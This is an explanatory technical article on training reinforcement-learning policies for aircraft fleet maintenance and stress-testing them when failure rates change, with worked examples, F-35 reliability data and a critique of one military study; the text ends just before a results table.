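# Testing and assuring reinforcement-learning policies for aircraft fleet maintenance when failure rates change

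## What does a learned fleet-maintenance policy decide, and how is it trained?

Fleet maintenance planners decide which aircraft fly, which go into the hangar and which spare parts to order, so that enough aircraft stay fit to fly at an acceptable cost. They still do much of this by hand or with simple rules, but researchers have trained policies that could make some of these decisions. A policy is a rule that maps the observed state of the fleet to a decision, and here it is usually a neural network. It is trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries out decisions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The simulator needs assumptions about how often parts fail, how fast they wear and how much the fleet must fly. Real fleets depart from all of these assumptions, so anyone who wants to rely on such a policy has to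 find out how it performs when the assumptions are wrong.

### The planning job

Aircraft of the same type wear at different rates because they differ in age and fly different missions. They also share a small number of repair bays, crews and spares, so sending one in for maintenance occupies a bay that another could use and leaves more flying to the rest. *Optimal plans and policies for the management of military aircraft fleets* (Marlow, Looker and Mukerjee, 2021) describes this problem for the Royal Australian Air Force's 12 C-130J transports. Despite disruption from unscheduled repairs, planners have to allocate flying and maintenance every day, arrange exercises and deployments by the month, work towards yearly flying targets, and spread the flying so that the fleet retires in an orderly way after 20 to 30 years.

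Operators traditionally schedule aircraft maintenance at fixed intervals. *Aircraft Maintenance Check Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning* (Andrade, Silva and colleagues, 2021) gives typical figures for airliners: a light A-check every two to three months, which takes a day; a C-check every 18 to 24 months, which takes one to three weeks; and a structural D-check every six to ten years, which can take two months. Each interval has limits in flight hours, flight cycles (one take-off and landing) and calendar days, and the aircraft must stop for a check at whichever limit it reaches first.

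Under condition-based maintenance (CBM), a component is serviced when its measured or predicted condition calls for it, rather than on a fixed schedule. When the decision is based on a forecast of failure, this is usually called predictive maintenance. The approach is attractive because scheduled maintenance keeps aircraft out of service and often leaves their condition unchanged. ReMAP's *Strategic action plan for future CBM adoption*, produced by a European research project on condition-based maintenance, estimates that scheduled maintenance accounts for about 80% of the time aircraft spend out of service, and that about 90% of those stops lead to no change in the aircraft's condition.

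### Failure rates and remaining life

Mean flight hours between failures (MFHBF) is the usual measure of how often a component fails. The failure rate is its reciprocal, so halving the MFHBF doubles the rate. If a component fails at a constant rate, its chance of failing during a flight of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/MFHBF). A five-hour flight therefore carries a 4.9% chance of failure when the MFHBF is 100 hours and a 9.5% chance when it is 50 hours.

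Many components do not fail at a constant rate. Wang and Gombolay (2022), in *Stochastic Resource Optimization over Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Failure-Predictive Maintenance Scheduling*, model failures with the Weibull distribution, under which the failure rate after *x* hours of use is

$$h(x) = \frac{k}{\lambda}\left(\frac{x}{\lambda}\right)^{k-1}$$

Here λ sets the time scale and *k* determines how the failure rate changes with age. When *k* equals 1, the rate is constant, so replacing a working part with a new one has no benefit. When *k* exceeds 1, the part wears out, and replacing it early can be worthwhile. Two components with the same MFHBF can therefore need different maintenance if their *k* values differ.

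MFHBF describes a population of parts, whereas remaining useful life (RUL) is a prediction of how long one part on one aircraft will work before it fails. Lee and Mitici (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for predictive aircraft maintenance using probabilistic Remaining-Useful-Life prognostics*, estimate RUL with a neural network that takes sensor data and returns a probability distribution. They update the estimate as new measurements arrive and use it to plan maintenance. The spread of the distribution matters to a planner as much as the average, because two parts that are each expected to last 30 more flights can differ in how likely they are to survive the next ten.

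### The job as a Markov decision process

RL requires the maintenance problem to be formulated mathematically as a Markov decision process. In *Aircraft fleet availability optimisation*, Vos, Peng and colleagues (2023) built a version small enough to follow in full. Its smallest fleet has two aircraft, each with a growing fatigue crack at a critical point in the airframe, and the policy makes one decision a day.

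- The **state** is the damage level of each aircraft, from 1 to 9. The levels divide up the crack length between 9 mm, as new, and 38.1 mm, which counts as failure.
- The **action** assigns each aircraft one of four things: an easy mission, a hard mission, standby or preventive maintenance.
- The **transition** is the change from one day's state to the next. Flying lengthens the crack, by an amount that depends on the mission, the present crack and a material constant that differs between aircraft. Maintenance takes a week and returns the crack to 9 mm. An aircraft whose crack passes the limit goes automatically to corrective maintenance, also for a week.
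- The **reward** is +1 for an easy mission, +2 for a hard one, −1 for standby, −10 for preventive maintenance and −100 for corrective maintenance.
- The **discount factor** γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

The aim is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on.

A rough calculation shows how failure rates affect the decision. Suppose an aircraft is close to the limit, and an easy mission today has a 7% chance of pushing the crack past it. Ignoring later days, flying is worth 1 − 0.07 × 100 = −6, which is better than the −10 for preventive maintenance. If the chance doubles to 14%, flying is worth −13 and maintenance is the better choice. The right time to stop flying therefore depends on how fast cracks grow, and a policy that times maintenance correctly for one growth rate will mistime it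 for another.

### Learning by trial and error

Vos and colleagues trained their policies with Q-learning. The program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of a state *s* and an action *a*. The number estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action in that state and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each simulated day the program corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

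Here *r* is the reward just received and *s′* is the fleet's next state. The term in brackets is the difference between the day's outcome, including the value of the next state, and the table's estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference to correct. For example, suppose the current entry is 20, the reward is 2, the best entry for the next state is 22, γ is 0.95 and α is 0.1. The difference is 2 + 0.95 × 22 − 20 = 2.9, so the entry rises by 0.1 × 2.9 to 20.29. Early in training, the program picks most actions at random to see what they lead to. Later it mostly picks the action with the highest entry, and the finished policy always does.

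With two aircraft, the policy flies both when damage is low and starts to use standby and maintenance when damage exceeds level 7. It tends to fly the less damaged aircraft, and it sends both to maintenance at the same time only when both are at level 9.

The table quickly becomes too large as the fleet grows. With *n* aircraft there are 9ⁿ states and 4ⁿ joint actions, so two aircraft need 1,296 entries and four need about 1.7 million. Vos and colleagues calculate that a table for six would take 8 GB of memory and one for seven 313 GB. Training time became a limit at smaller fleet sizes. Their search tried 78% of the state–action pairs for two aircraft but only 30.5% for four. It covered high damage levels least because aircraft spend little time there, even though wrong decisions have the worst consequences at those levels.

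*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard response to this "curse of dimensionality", which is to replace the stored table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-values from the state. Experience in one state then carries over to similar ones. This only partly solves the fleet problem, because the network still needs an output for every joint action, and for four aircraft that means 256 outputs from four inputs. Researchers therefore split the decision into smaller ones. Wang and Gombolay's network assigns one maintenance crew to one aircraft at a time, taking account of the assignments it has already made. Andrade and colleagues' network picks one aircraft per step. Smart Commander, a military fleet system by Si, Lu and colleagues (2026), uses separate networks for missions, aircraft,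 repair bays and spare parts.

### Why training happens in a simulator

For the four-aircraft fleet, Vos and colleagues ran a million training episodes of five years each, or five million years of operation. Many of the decisions were random, including decisions to fly worn aircraft until they failed. No operator could allow this. Old maintenance records are a poor substitute because, as ReMAP points out, operators usually replace or repair parts long before the end of their life, so the records contain few failures to learn from.

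The usual training tool is a discrete-event simulation, a computer model that moves a fleet from event to event, such as take-off, failure, repair and delivery of a part. Many of the simulators instead advance by a fixed time step. Every simulated hour, AirME, which Wang and Gombolay built in consultation with aerospace companies, applies the policy's maintenance decisions, updates the aircraft and crews, randomly selects which components fail, adds up repair costs and income from flights, and releases the aircraft whose repairs or flights have ended.

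The assumed failure rates enter through the random draw. In the Markov decision process, they are part of the transition probabilities. The Q-learning formula contains no failure rate, but risky actions end up with low values if they led to failures often enough in training. Wang and Gombolay deliberately exclude the Weibull parameters from the policy's inputs, so it has to infer what it needs from observations such as operating time, number of take-offs and engine status. The learned policy therefore still depends on the failure rates used in training.

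A learned policy is awkward to correct when failure rates change, because training mixes their effects with those of repair times, delivery times and mission demand across thousands of weights, leaving an engineer no single number to change. Marlow and colleagues, who use stochastic optimisation, fit failure distributions to each C-130J's records and enter them in the model explicitly, so a planner who sees more failures can refit the distributions and run the model again. A learned policy still responds to what it can observe, so an aircraft whose crack grows faster reaches level 8 sooner and goes in for maintenance sooner. But the policy's decisions at level 8 are still based on how much time was left before failure in training. Failure rates are only one of the conditions that can differ between training and use, a difference known as distribution shift.

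### What the approved programme fixes

Each aircraft type has an approved maintenance programme that sets mandatory inspections and life limits. A life limit is the point at which a part must be removed, whatever its condition. Human planners and the learned policy can choose only within these bounds.

In Andrade and colleagues' system, which they tested on data from 45 real aircraft, the policy decides only which aircraft's check to schedule next. The manufacturer's planning document sets the check intervals, and a fixed procedure places each check on the latest day before its due date that has a free hangar slot. If no such day exists, the procedure can use a tolerance beyond the limit, but the airline must ask the aviation authority for permission and deduct the overrun from the next interval. *Mixed-integer optimization for multi-year military aircraft fleet management* (Vescovi, Cestari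 and colleagues, 2026), a study with Italian Air Force officers, uses mathematical optimisation and no RL. It treats the same kind of limit as a hard constraint, so no aircraft may receive more flight hours than it has left before its next inspection. Inspections follow a fixed cycle, and the major one can take place only in specialised docks.

Within these bounds, a policy still makes important decisions: when in its window to do each task, which aircraft flies each mission, which one gets the next free bay, what spares to order, and whether to do preventive work beyond the required minimum. Some research simulators omit the bounds. In the one by Vos and colleagues, no inspection is mandatory, and a policy can keep flying an aircraft until its crack passes the limit, which incurs a penalty of 100. A policy trained there has more authority than any real planner, and its scores should be interpreted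 accordingly.

Developers can restore some limits with an action mask, software that removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. In *Planning or Learning*, Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026) tried this on six machine bearings that share one maintenance crew. Their mask ruled out doing nothing whenever a working bearing had less than 25% of its life left. It reduced failures but did not eliminate them. A mask enforces only the rule written into it, and this one still let the policy service a different bearing from the one below 25%.

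### From a poor decision to harm

A poor decision to defer a task can leave an aircraft flying with a developing fault. ReMAP's six-month trial produced two examples, though there the manual caused the delay and the algorithm was right. Prognostic models flagged a component, but technicians found it within the permitted limits and left it on the aircraft, and it failed a few weeks later. A learned policy can cause the same sequence itself, because RL normally weighs the cost of a failure against other costs. Lee and colleagues found that their RL policies still allowed some failures even when the penalty was high. They also note that the consequences of deferral may appear only hundreds or thousands of steps later, which makes it hard for training to connect a failure with the decision that caused it. The simulators above record a failure as expense and lost time on the ground, and none represents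 accidents, so a good score does not show that the failures a policy allows are harmless.

A higher failure rate can also cause harm by overloading the repair bays. Suppose a fleet flies 50 hours a day, has a component failure every 25 flight hours, and needs a bay for two days per repair. Repairs then occupy four bays on average, so a base with six has spare capacity. If the failure rate doubles, the fleet needs eight bays. Six bays can finish only three repairs a day against four new failures, so the queue grows by one aircraft a day as long as the fleet keeps flying 50 hours a day. A policy trained when bays were plentiful may keep sending aircraft in for optional work, which lengthens the queue. A long queue creates pressure to defer tasks, which leads to more aircraft flying with faults.

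Scheduled work can cause the same jam. Vescovi and colleagues warn that readiness is at risk when many aircraft are nearing an inspection at the same time and something unexpected happens. Headline readiness figures may not show this risk. Marlow and colleagues cite a US Army battalion that reported 89% of its Black Hawk helicopters as fully mission capable in 1995 but could send only 9 of 24 to Bosnia.

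### How close such policies are to real use

Airlines are adopting AI for maintenance planning, but apparently not reinforcement learning, which none of the accounts cited here mentions. *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* (Aviation Week, June 2026) reports that the airline is rolling out AISmartPlan after a three-month live trial. The platform matches technicians to aircraft and fits tasks to the available ground time. The airline's parent company, IAG, has also deployed a tool that compares millions of scenarios for engine maintenance; TechInformed, a technology news site, describes its output as suggestions to the maintenance teams. In October 2026, Boeing launched Dataliner, which combines scattered airline data with Boeing's engineering knowledge, according to Orban (2026) in *Boeing launches Dataliner to connect airline maintenance and fleet data*.

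ReMAP came closer to a live test of learned planning. *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the project's final report on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, describes a six-month demonstration on systems from two aircraft fleets. The demonstration combined eight health-monitoring solutions with a couple of planning models, and the project concluded that ground time for maintenance could fall by 20%. The team also found that human planners use a wider range of information than its scheduling algorithms received, and recommended using automation to support human decisions.

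The RL policies have so far been tested only in simulation. Andrade and colleagues used real airline data, but they compared their schedules with the airline's own estimates rather than trying them in operation. In April 2026, Si and colleagues still listed field trials with real aircraft data as future work.

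## How is a stress test on failure rates built and scored?

In a stress test, the tester runs a trained policy in a simulator whose conditions differ from those of its training, and compares the scores. The result depends on which condition the tester changes and by how much, whether the policy may learn from the change, and which score the tester reports. Two teams that make different choices can publish very different figures for the same policy.

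### What can change between training and use

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of a Markov decision process into five parts and defines a distribution shift as a change in the rule that generates at least one of them. For a fleet, shifts in these parts correspond roughly to the following changes.

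| Part of the decision process | Example of a change in a fleet |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The fleet begins with older aircraft, more open faults or fewer spares |
| Observation | A sensor drifts, or RUL forecasts become too optimistic |
| Policy implementation | The operator runs the network at a lower numerical precision |
| Transition | Parts wear or fail faster, or repairs and deliveries take longer |
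| Reward | The price of a part or the penalty for a missed mission changes |

Heavier mission demand changes the starting state if the simulator draws the whole month's missions at the start, or the transitions if missions arrive during the month. Real demand can jump at short notice. Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports a warning from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that cost projections for the F-35 fighter predate a combat operation and may omit its extra flight hours. Extra flying produces more failures per day even if the MFHBF stays the same, so a tester has to distinguish heavier demand from a change in the MFHBF.

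Unlike the other changes, a change in reward alters a fixed policy's score but not its decisions, unless the policy takes prices as inputs. Smart Commander, the military system by Si and colleagues, takes repair costs and part prices as inputs, but not MFHBF.

The timing of the change matters too. It can come between training and use, during operation, or both.

Wibowo and colleagues tested whether good performance under one kind of change carries over to another. They trained three standard RL algorithms to reach a target on a 30 × 30 grid: deep Q-network (DQN), and A2C and PPO, which adjust action probabilities directly. After 250 of 400 episodes, they changed one part of the process and let learning continue. When the obstacles began to move (a change in the transitions), DQN's average success rate fell from 96% to 80% and PPO's from 73% to 46%. When they instead shifted the program's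 view of the grid by one cell (a change in the observations), DQN's rate fell to 44% while PPO's rose slightly to 76%.

Results varied widely across the five runs, and a grid with ten obstacles is very different from an air base, so the percentages are of little use for predicting how a policy would perform on a fleet. The more useful result is that DQN coped better with one change and PPO with the other. In published results for a policy that did not keep learning, the effect also depended on the type of change. In a benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed, random noise in a simulated running robot's observations cut its score by 84%, while noise of the same nominal size in its actions cut it by 34%. A maintenance policy that does well when failure rates double may therefore still do badly when its sensors drift.

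### Running the scaling test

For failure rates, the simplest test is the one that Si and colleagues use. They multiply the MFHBF of every component by the same scaling factor ε:

$$\text{MFHBF}_{\text{eff}} = \varepsilon \times \text{MFHBF}_{\text{nominal}}$$

Their simulated aircraft has five groups of components. The third column below applies ε = 0.5.

| Component group | Nominal MFHBF (hours) | MFHBF at ε = 0.5 | Repair time (hours) | Warning before failure (hours) |
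|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 120 | 60 | 24 | 0 |
| Flight controls | 300 | 150 | 24 | 0 |
| Power | 250 | 125 | 120 | 80 |
| Structure | 500 | 250 | 60 | 100 |
| Mechatronics, such as ejection seats and weapon racks | 100 | 50 | 36 | 40 |

If the groups fail independently and at constant rates, each aircraft has a failure about every 36 flight hours in the nominal case and every 18 at ε = 0.5. For parts whose lives follow a Weibull distribution, the tester multiplies the scale λ by ε and keeps the shape *k* fixed, which also multiplies the mean life by ε.

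The tester also has to decide which other quantities should change with the MFHBF. The equation leaves warning times unchanged, so an 80-hour warning covers 32% of the average interval between power-system failures in the nominal case, but 64% when the interval halves. The policy then faces more failures but gets earlier notice relative to the interval between them. If failures became more frequent because faults developed twice as fast, the warnings would shorten too, and the test would be harder.

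The next step is to choose a range for ε. Si and colleagues use 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 2.0, which run from doubled to halved failure rates. Values above 1 are worth including because a policy can also lose money by maintaining a fleet too often after it has become more reliable.

The tester then freezes the policy, which means that its weights stay fixed, it takes no more random exploratory actions, and the same network runs at every value of ε. A policy with a memory of recent failures may still change its behaviour during the run, but it counts as frozen as long as its weights do not change. Any rule-based policy in the comparison should also keep its old thresholds.

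The alternative is to train a new policy for each ε. This measures how well the training method works when the developer already knows the new failure rates, which is useful for comparing methods. But an operator whose parts have just started failing twice as often has only the old policy. Si and colleagues do not state which approach they used, and the meaning of their robustness figures depends on it.

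Every policy should be tested on the same random scenarios, or one may look better only because its scenarios happened to be easier. To arrange this, the tester can draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1 for each part in advance and convert it into a life of λ(−ln *u*)^(1/k) hours. Each policy then receives the same sequence of parts, and at ε = 0.5 every part lasts exactly half as long as it did at ε = 1. Missions, repair times and deliveries each need a separate random sequence. If they all share one, a single different decision shifts every later draw and the scenarios no longer match.

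The last step is to score the runs. Si and colleagues record measures including the availability rate, the mission success rate, the total cost and the cost per unit of mission reward. None of these is reliable on its own. The mission success rate counts only attempted missions, and Smart Commander chooses which missions to attempt. Under harsher conditions, a policy can keep this rate high by declining difficult missions, and it can keep availability high by flying less. Both rates should therefore be reported with the number of missions flown.

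### How wide should the range be?

The range should cover departures that have occurred in real fleets, and the F-35 has unusually good public data. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal 2023, compares the US fleet's flight hours between failures with the programme's required values. A critical failure makes the aircraft unsafe to fly or prevents it from completing one of its defined missions. A design-controllable failure comes from a design flaw that the contractor is responsible for. Each figure covers the three months up to the date shown.

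| Variant and type of failure | Required hours | May 2022 | May 2023 | May 2023 ÷ required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A, critical | 20 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 0.53 |
| F-35B, critical | 12 | 8.8 | 11.1 | 0.93 |
| F-35C, critical | 14 | 16.2 | 9.6 | 0.69 |
| F-35A, design-controllable | 6.0 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 2.03 |
| F-35B, design-controllable | 4.0 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 1.68 |
| F-35C, design-controllable | 4.0 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 0.85 |

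The last column gives the ε that a policy trained on the requirements would have encountered. For the F-35A alone, it ranges from 0.53 to 2.03 in the same three months, depending on which failures are counted. A range of 0.5 to 2 is therefore a reasonable first choice, but ε can fall lower. The F-35C's interval between design-controllable failures fell from 8.8 to 3.4 hours in a year, a factor of 0.39, so a policy trained on the 2022 figure would have needed a test well below ε = 0.5.

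These ratios are rough because requirements are targets rather than forecasts, and the figures describe whole aircraft over short periods. DOT&E notes that the interval between critical failures has always fluctuated widely. Many F-35s also fly with failed parts while waiting for replacements, which DOT&E says makes the fleet look more reliable than one that gets its parts quickly.

The F-35's reliability also did not improve steadily as the aircraft matured. Under the programme's growth plan, the F-35A was due to reach maturity at 75,000 flight hours. It passed that mark in July 2018, but DOT&E found that it still missed its reliability and maintainability thresholds. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2024, the F-35A's interval between critical failures peaked in fiscal 2020 and then declined. The F-35C's interval rose above its requirement in 2021 and fell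 in each of the next two years. The following year's report, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, still described improvements as difficult to sustain. For a policy maintaining this fleet, ε would have changed over time, and differently for each variant.

Failure rates and repair times also moved together. In the fiscal 2023 data, repairing a critical failure on an F-35A took 8.0 hours of active work against a required 4.0. Failures were also almost twice as frequent as the requirement allowed, so repair time per flight hour was 3.8 times what was planned. A test that doubles failure rates but leaves repair times unchanged reproduces only about a third of that increase.

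Availability figures are a poor guide to ε. According to Janes, GAO found in June 2026 that the F-35's mission capable rate, the share of time an aircraft can fly at least one of its missions, had fallen from 67% to 44%. GAO attributes the drop to both supply and maintenance. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report says that two reliability measures improved with little apparent effect on availability, and it recommends more spares as the most effective near-term remedy. Delivery times for parts therefore need a separate stress test.

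Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan, an engine for the Airbus A320neo, shows a different kind of departure. In 2022 the US aviation regulator (FAA) ordered ultrasonic inspections of the engine's turbine disks after a disk in another engine model broke and sent debris through the cowling. Aviation Week's *FAA Mandates Pratt & Whitney PW1100G Checks, Reveals Potential New Issue* reports about 2,070 affected disks. Then a compressor rotor in a geared turbofan broke apart, and the crew had to abort a take-off. The manufacturer traced the break to a similar flaw in its powdered metal.

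The FAA (2024) concluded that parts from certain production runs were "susceptible to failure significantly earlier than previously determined". It ordered inspections for cracks and the early replacement of five types of rotating part, but exempted parts made from metal produced before November 2015 or after September 2021. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* ordered inspections on related engine families because of the same event. Hartford Business Journal reports that more than 1,000 engines had to be removed for inspection and that the manufacturer's parent company expects to pay airlines around $700 million in 2026. FlightGlobal's *Pratt & Whitney’s GTF deliveries increased 6% in 2025* counts hundreds of grounded aircraft.

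The FAA's orders do not give a ratio of new to old life, so this case cannot be used to set ε. It matters because it has two features that raising every failure rate by a constant factor would not reproduce. First, two broken parts prompted the three orders, and most of the burden on airlines came from the removals and inspections that followed. Second, the problem affected engines from the same production years at the same time.

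### Performance loss and regret

Let J(π, ε) be the average score of a policy π in the simulator at scaling factor ε, and let π₀ be the frozen policy, trained at ε = 1. The relative performance loss is

$$L(\varepsilon) = \frac{J(\pi_0, 1) - J(\pi_0, \varepsilon)}{J(\pi_0, 1)}$$

For costs, where lower is better, the numerator changes sign. Wibowo and colleagues use the same formula, but they also report raw scores because a policy can lose little of its score and still perform poorly. In a driving benchmark that they reanalysed, a method called DrQ lost 40% of its score in the hardest weather and another, SRM, lost 51%. SRM still scored 45 to DrQ's 23 because its initial score was much higher.

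The percentage change also depends on whether the measure counts aircraft that can fly or aircraft that cannot. If availability falls from 96% to 92%, the relative loss is 4.2%, but the share of the fleet that cannot fly doubles from 4% to 8%.

A deeper problem is that the loss combines two effects. Any policy would do worse with less reliable aircraft, including one designed for them. Regret removes this part by comparing the frozen policy with π*, the best policy for the changed conditions:

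$$R(\varepsilon) = J(\pi^*_\varepsilon, \varepsilon) - J(\pi_0, \varepsilon)$$

A single component is simple enough to calculate both. Suppose its life follows a Weibull distribution with shape 3 and scale 1,000 hours, and a failure costs 10 times as much as a planned replacement. The policy is one number, the age *T* at which to replace a part that has not yet failed. With a planned replacement as the unit of cost, the long-run cost per hour is

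$$C(T) = \frac{S(T) + 10\,[1 - S(T)]}{\int_0^T S(t)\,dt}, \qquad S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^3}$$

S(t) is the chance that a part survives to age *t*. The numerator is the average cost of one cycle, from a new part to its replacement, and the denominator is the cycle's average length.

The cost is lowest, at 3.95 units per 1,000 hours, with a replacement age of about 380 hours. About 5% of cycles then end in failure. If the scale is halved to 500 hours and the replacement age stays at 380, 36% of cycles end in failure and the cost rises 3.1-fold, to 12.3. A planner who knew about the change would replace at about 190 hours, and the cost would be 7.9, twice the original. The harsher conditions therefore double the cost, and the outdated replacement age multiplies it again by about 1.56. The same calculation at the other values of ε used by Si and colleagues gives the following results.

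| ε | Cost per 1,000 hours, replacing at 380 hours | Best replacement age (hours) | Cost at best age | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.3 | 190 | 7.9 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 305 | 4.9 | 1.05 |
| 1.0 | 3.95 | 380 | 3.95 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 2.8 | 765 | 2.0 | 1.41 |

At ε = 2 the frozen policy replaces parts far too early and costs 41% more than necessary, yet it appears to pass because the cost falls by 30%, which makes the performance loss negative. At ε = 0.8 the old replacement age is only 5% worse than the best one, but at ε = 0.5 it is 56% worse, so testing only small changes and extrapolating would miss the larger loss.

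Setting ε = 0.5, usually described as "doubled failure rates", exactly doubles them only for parts that fail at a constant rate. In the example, the part has a shape parameter of 3, so halving the scale multiplies its failure rate at any given age by 2³, or eight. With replacement at 380 hours, failures in service rise about sevenfold, from 0.14 to 1.05 per 1,000 hours. The same ε can therefore increase failures by very different amounts in two simulators, depending on how their parts wear out and how much preventive work the policy does.

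Nobody knows the best policy for a whole fleet, so the practical way to estimate regret is to train a new policy at each ε and compare the frozen one with it. If the new policy falls short of the best possible, the estimated regret is too low. A plain performance loss, such as the 3.2% that Si and colleagues report for doubled failure rates, doesn't require a comparison policy at each ε.

### Worst cases and bad months

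A test over several values of ε produces several scores, and averaging them hides the bad ones. The worst case over the range is the lowest score, or the highest regret, at any tested ε. In the replacement example, both measures are worst at 0.5, but if the range had run from 0.8 to 2, the cost would have been highest at 0.8 and the cost ratio highest at 2. A worst case is also hard to interpret without the range, because a tester can improve it by leaving out the harshest value.

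Tail measures describe the worst outcomes that chance produces at a single ε. Suppose one policy keeps 85% of the fleet available every month, while another keeps 90% available in nine months out of ten and 40% in the tenth. Both average 85%. The average over the worst tenth of months, often called the conditional value at risk, is 85% for the first policy and 40% for the second. A commander who needs a minimum number of aircraft might prefer a simpler measure, such as the chance that availability falls below 70%. Estimating either measure takes many more simulated months than estimating an average, because most runs contain no bad month.

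### Changes that uniform scaling leaves out

Scaling every failure rate by the same factor keeps the mix of failures the same, so it doesn't test whether the policy can cope with a different mix. In Si and colleagues' nominal fleet, doubling only the power system's failure rate would raise the number of failures by about 14% but repair hours by 39%, because each power system repair takes five days. Doubling only the mechatronic failure rate would raise failures by 36% and repair hours by 29%. Avionics failures come without warning, so a policy cannot use forecasts to prevent them and has to rely on spares and free repair bays. With little extra effort, a tester can scale one component's failure rate at a time to see which assumption matters most.

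A change in failure rates part-way through a run is harder for the policy to handle than the same change from the start, because by then it has stocked spares and planned maintenance for the old rate, and new parts take time to arrive. The average over the whole run understates the effect because it includes the good period before the change. Wibowo and colleagues propose measuring the immediate drop in performance, the lowest point and the time until performance returns to a chosen target. A frozen policy can recover only through the kinds of decisions it was trained to make, such as working through a queue.

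Correlated failures can cause serious harm even when the average failure rate stays the same. If 12 aircraft each have a 5% chance of being grounded by an engine fault this month, and the faults are independent, the chance that four or more are grounded is about 0.2%. If all the engines come from one production batch and share the same fault, there is a 5% chance that all 12 are grounded. The expected number of grounded aircraft is 0.6 in both cases, so ε = 1 in both. A simulator used to test for a problem like the geared turbofan's has to assign parts to production batches and allow a whole batch to need inspection at once.

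The way parts wear out can also change while the MFHBF stays the same. Suppose the component in the replacement example keeps its mean life of 893 hours, but its shape parameter falls from 3 to 1, which makes the failure rate constant. Replacing at 380 hours then costs 13.3 units per 1,000 hours. This is 3.4 times the original cost, a larger increase than halving the mean life caused. The best response is to stop planned replacements altogether, but that still costs 11.2 units per 1,000 hours. A test that only rescales the MFHBF cannot detect this weakness, so the stress test also needs a range for the shape parameter.

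## How did one military fleet policy perform when failure rates doubled?

In a study published in April 2026, Si and colleagues ran the uniform scaling test on Smart Commander, their military fleet system. They report that doubling the failure rates reduced its performance by 3.2%, compared with 12.8% for a simpler learned policy. But they do not state which measure fell by 3.2%, and their published parameters suggest the simulated repair bays were mostly empty. With that much spare capacity, almost any sensible policy could handle twice as many failures.

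### One network for each kind of decision

Smart Commander divides the work among four deep Q-networks. The General Commander accepts or declines each mission. The Flight Commander assigns each aircraft to a mission, standby or maintenance. The Maintenance Commander fills the repair bays, and the Resource Commander chooses which parts to order, how many, and from which supplier. The General Commander chooses again only after the accepted missions end, while the other three choose every simulated hour.

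This division keeps the networks small. Twelve aircraft with three options each, and six bays that can each be used or left empty, allow 3¹² × 2⁶, or about 34 million, combinations, not counting parts orders. The Flight Commander has only 36 outputs, one per option for each aircraft, and the Maintenance Commander has 12.

Each network has its own reward:

- The **Flight Commander** gains a mission's value if the mission succeeds and loses twice that value if it fails. It also earns a bonus for the share of the fleet that is available.
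- The **Maintenance Commander** loses the cost of each repair, plus a charge for each hour the repair takes.
- The **Resource Commander** loses the price of the parts it orders, plus charges for delivery time and storage.
- The **General Commander** receives the Flight Commander's reward, plus 0.7 times the Maintenance Commander's and 0.2 times the Resource Commander's.

With the double penalty for failure, and ignoring other costs, a mission is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above two thirds. Suppose a mission has a 75% chance of success, and only component failures at a constant rate can stop it. If the failure rate doubles, the chance falls to 0.75², or 56%, and declining the mission becomes the right decision. A General Commander trained at the old rate could easily keep accepting such missions.

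A more basic problem is that the maintenance and resource rewards contain only costs, so the Maintenance Commander would score highest by never repairing anything and the Resource Commander by never ordering parts. The simulated fleet stayed in service, so something else, perhaps a rule in the simulator, must have made these two networks act. Si and colleagues do not describe it, although these networks must handle most of the extra work when failures double.

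The networks also differ in how soon they can respond to a change. Only two of the four networks, the General and Flight Commanders, receive a life value for each aircraft. The Resource Commander's inputs are missions, prices, delivery times, stocks, storage costs and the current use of the bays. It can therefore react to more frequent failures only after repairs have increased or stocks have fallen, and then the new parts still have to arrive.

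Training starts with few aircraft, short missions and plentiful resources, and the scenarios gradually become harder. The program stores past decisions and learns most often from those whose outcomes it predicted worst. The share of random decisions starts at 100% and repeatedly shrinks by 0.5% of its current value. If it shrinks once per episode, as the pseudocode indicates, about 8% of decisions are still random after 500 episodes, although the listed final value is 1%.

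### The simulated air base

The standard scenario has 12 aircraft, six repair bays and five types of component, each available from three suppliers. Missions need two to eight aircraft and last two to ten hours. One episode covers 720 hours (30 days), so the 500 training episodes amount to 41 years of operation. Training took about seven minutes. Si and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which set the sequence of chance events, and averaged the results.

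In the simulator, a component's health declines steadily with wear and can drop suddenly, for example from combat damage. Repair times vary randomly around the averages given earlier. The component table also includes the following values.

| Component group | Repair cost ($000) | "Failure probability" | Detection delay (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 5 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Flight controls | 7 | 0.10 | 2 |
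| Power | 20 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Structure | 15 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Mechatronics | 10 | 0.20 | 2 |

The failure probabilities are not explained. They cannot be chances per flight hour, because mechatronic systems would then fail every five hours instead of every 100. They may describe a separate source of failures, such as sudden faults during missions. If so, the stress test did not quite double the number of failures, because the scaling factor ε changes only the mean flight hours between failures (MFHBF).

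### Results at the original failure rates

Si and colleagues compared Smart Commander with a rule-based policy and with "flat" RL, in which one learned policy makes all the decisions. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five seeds. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft.

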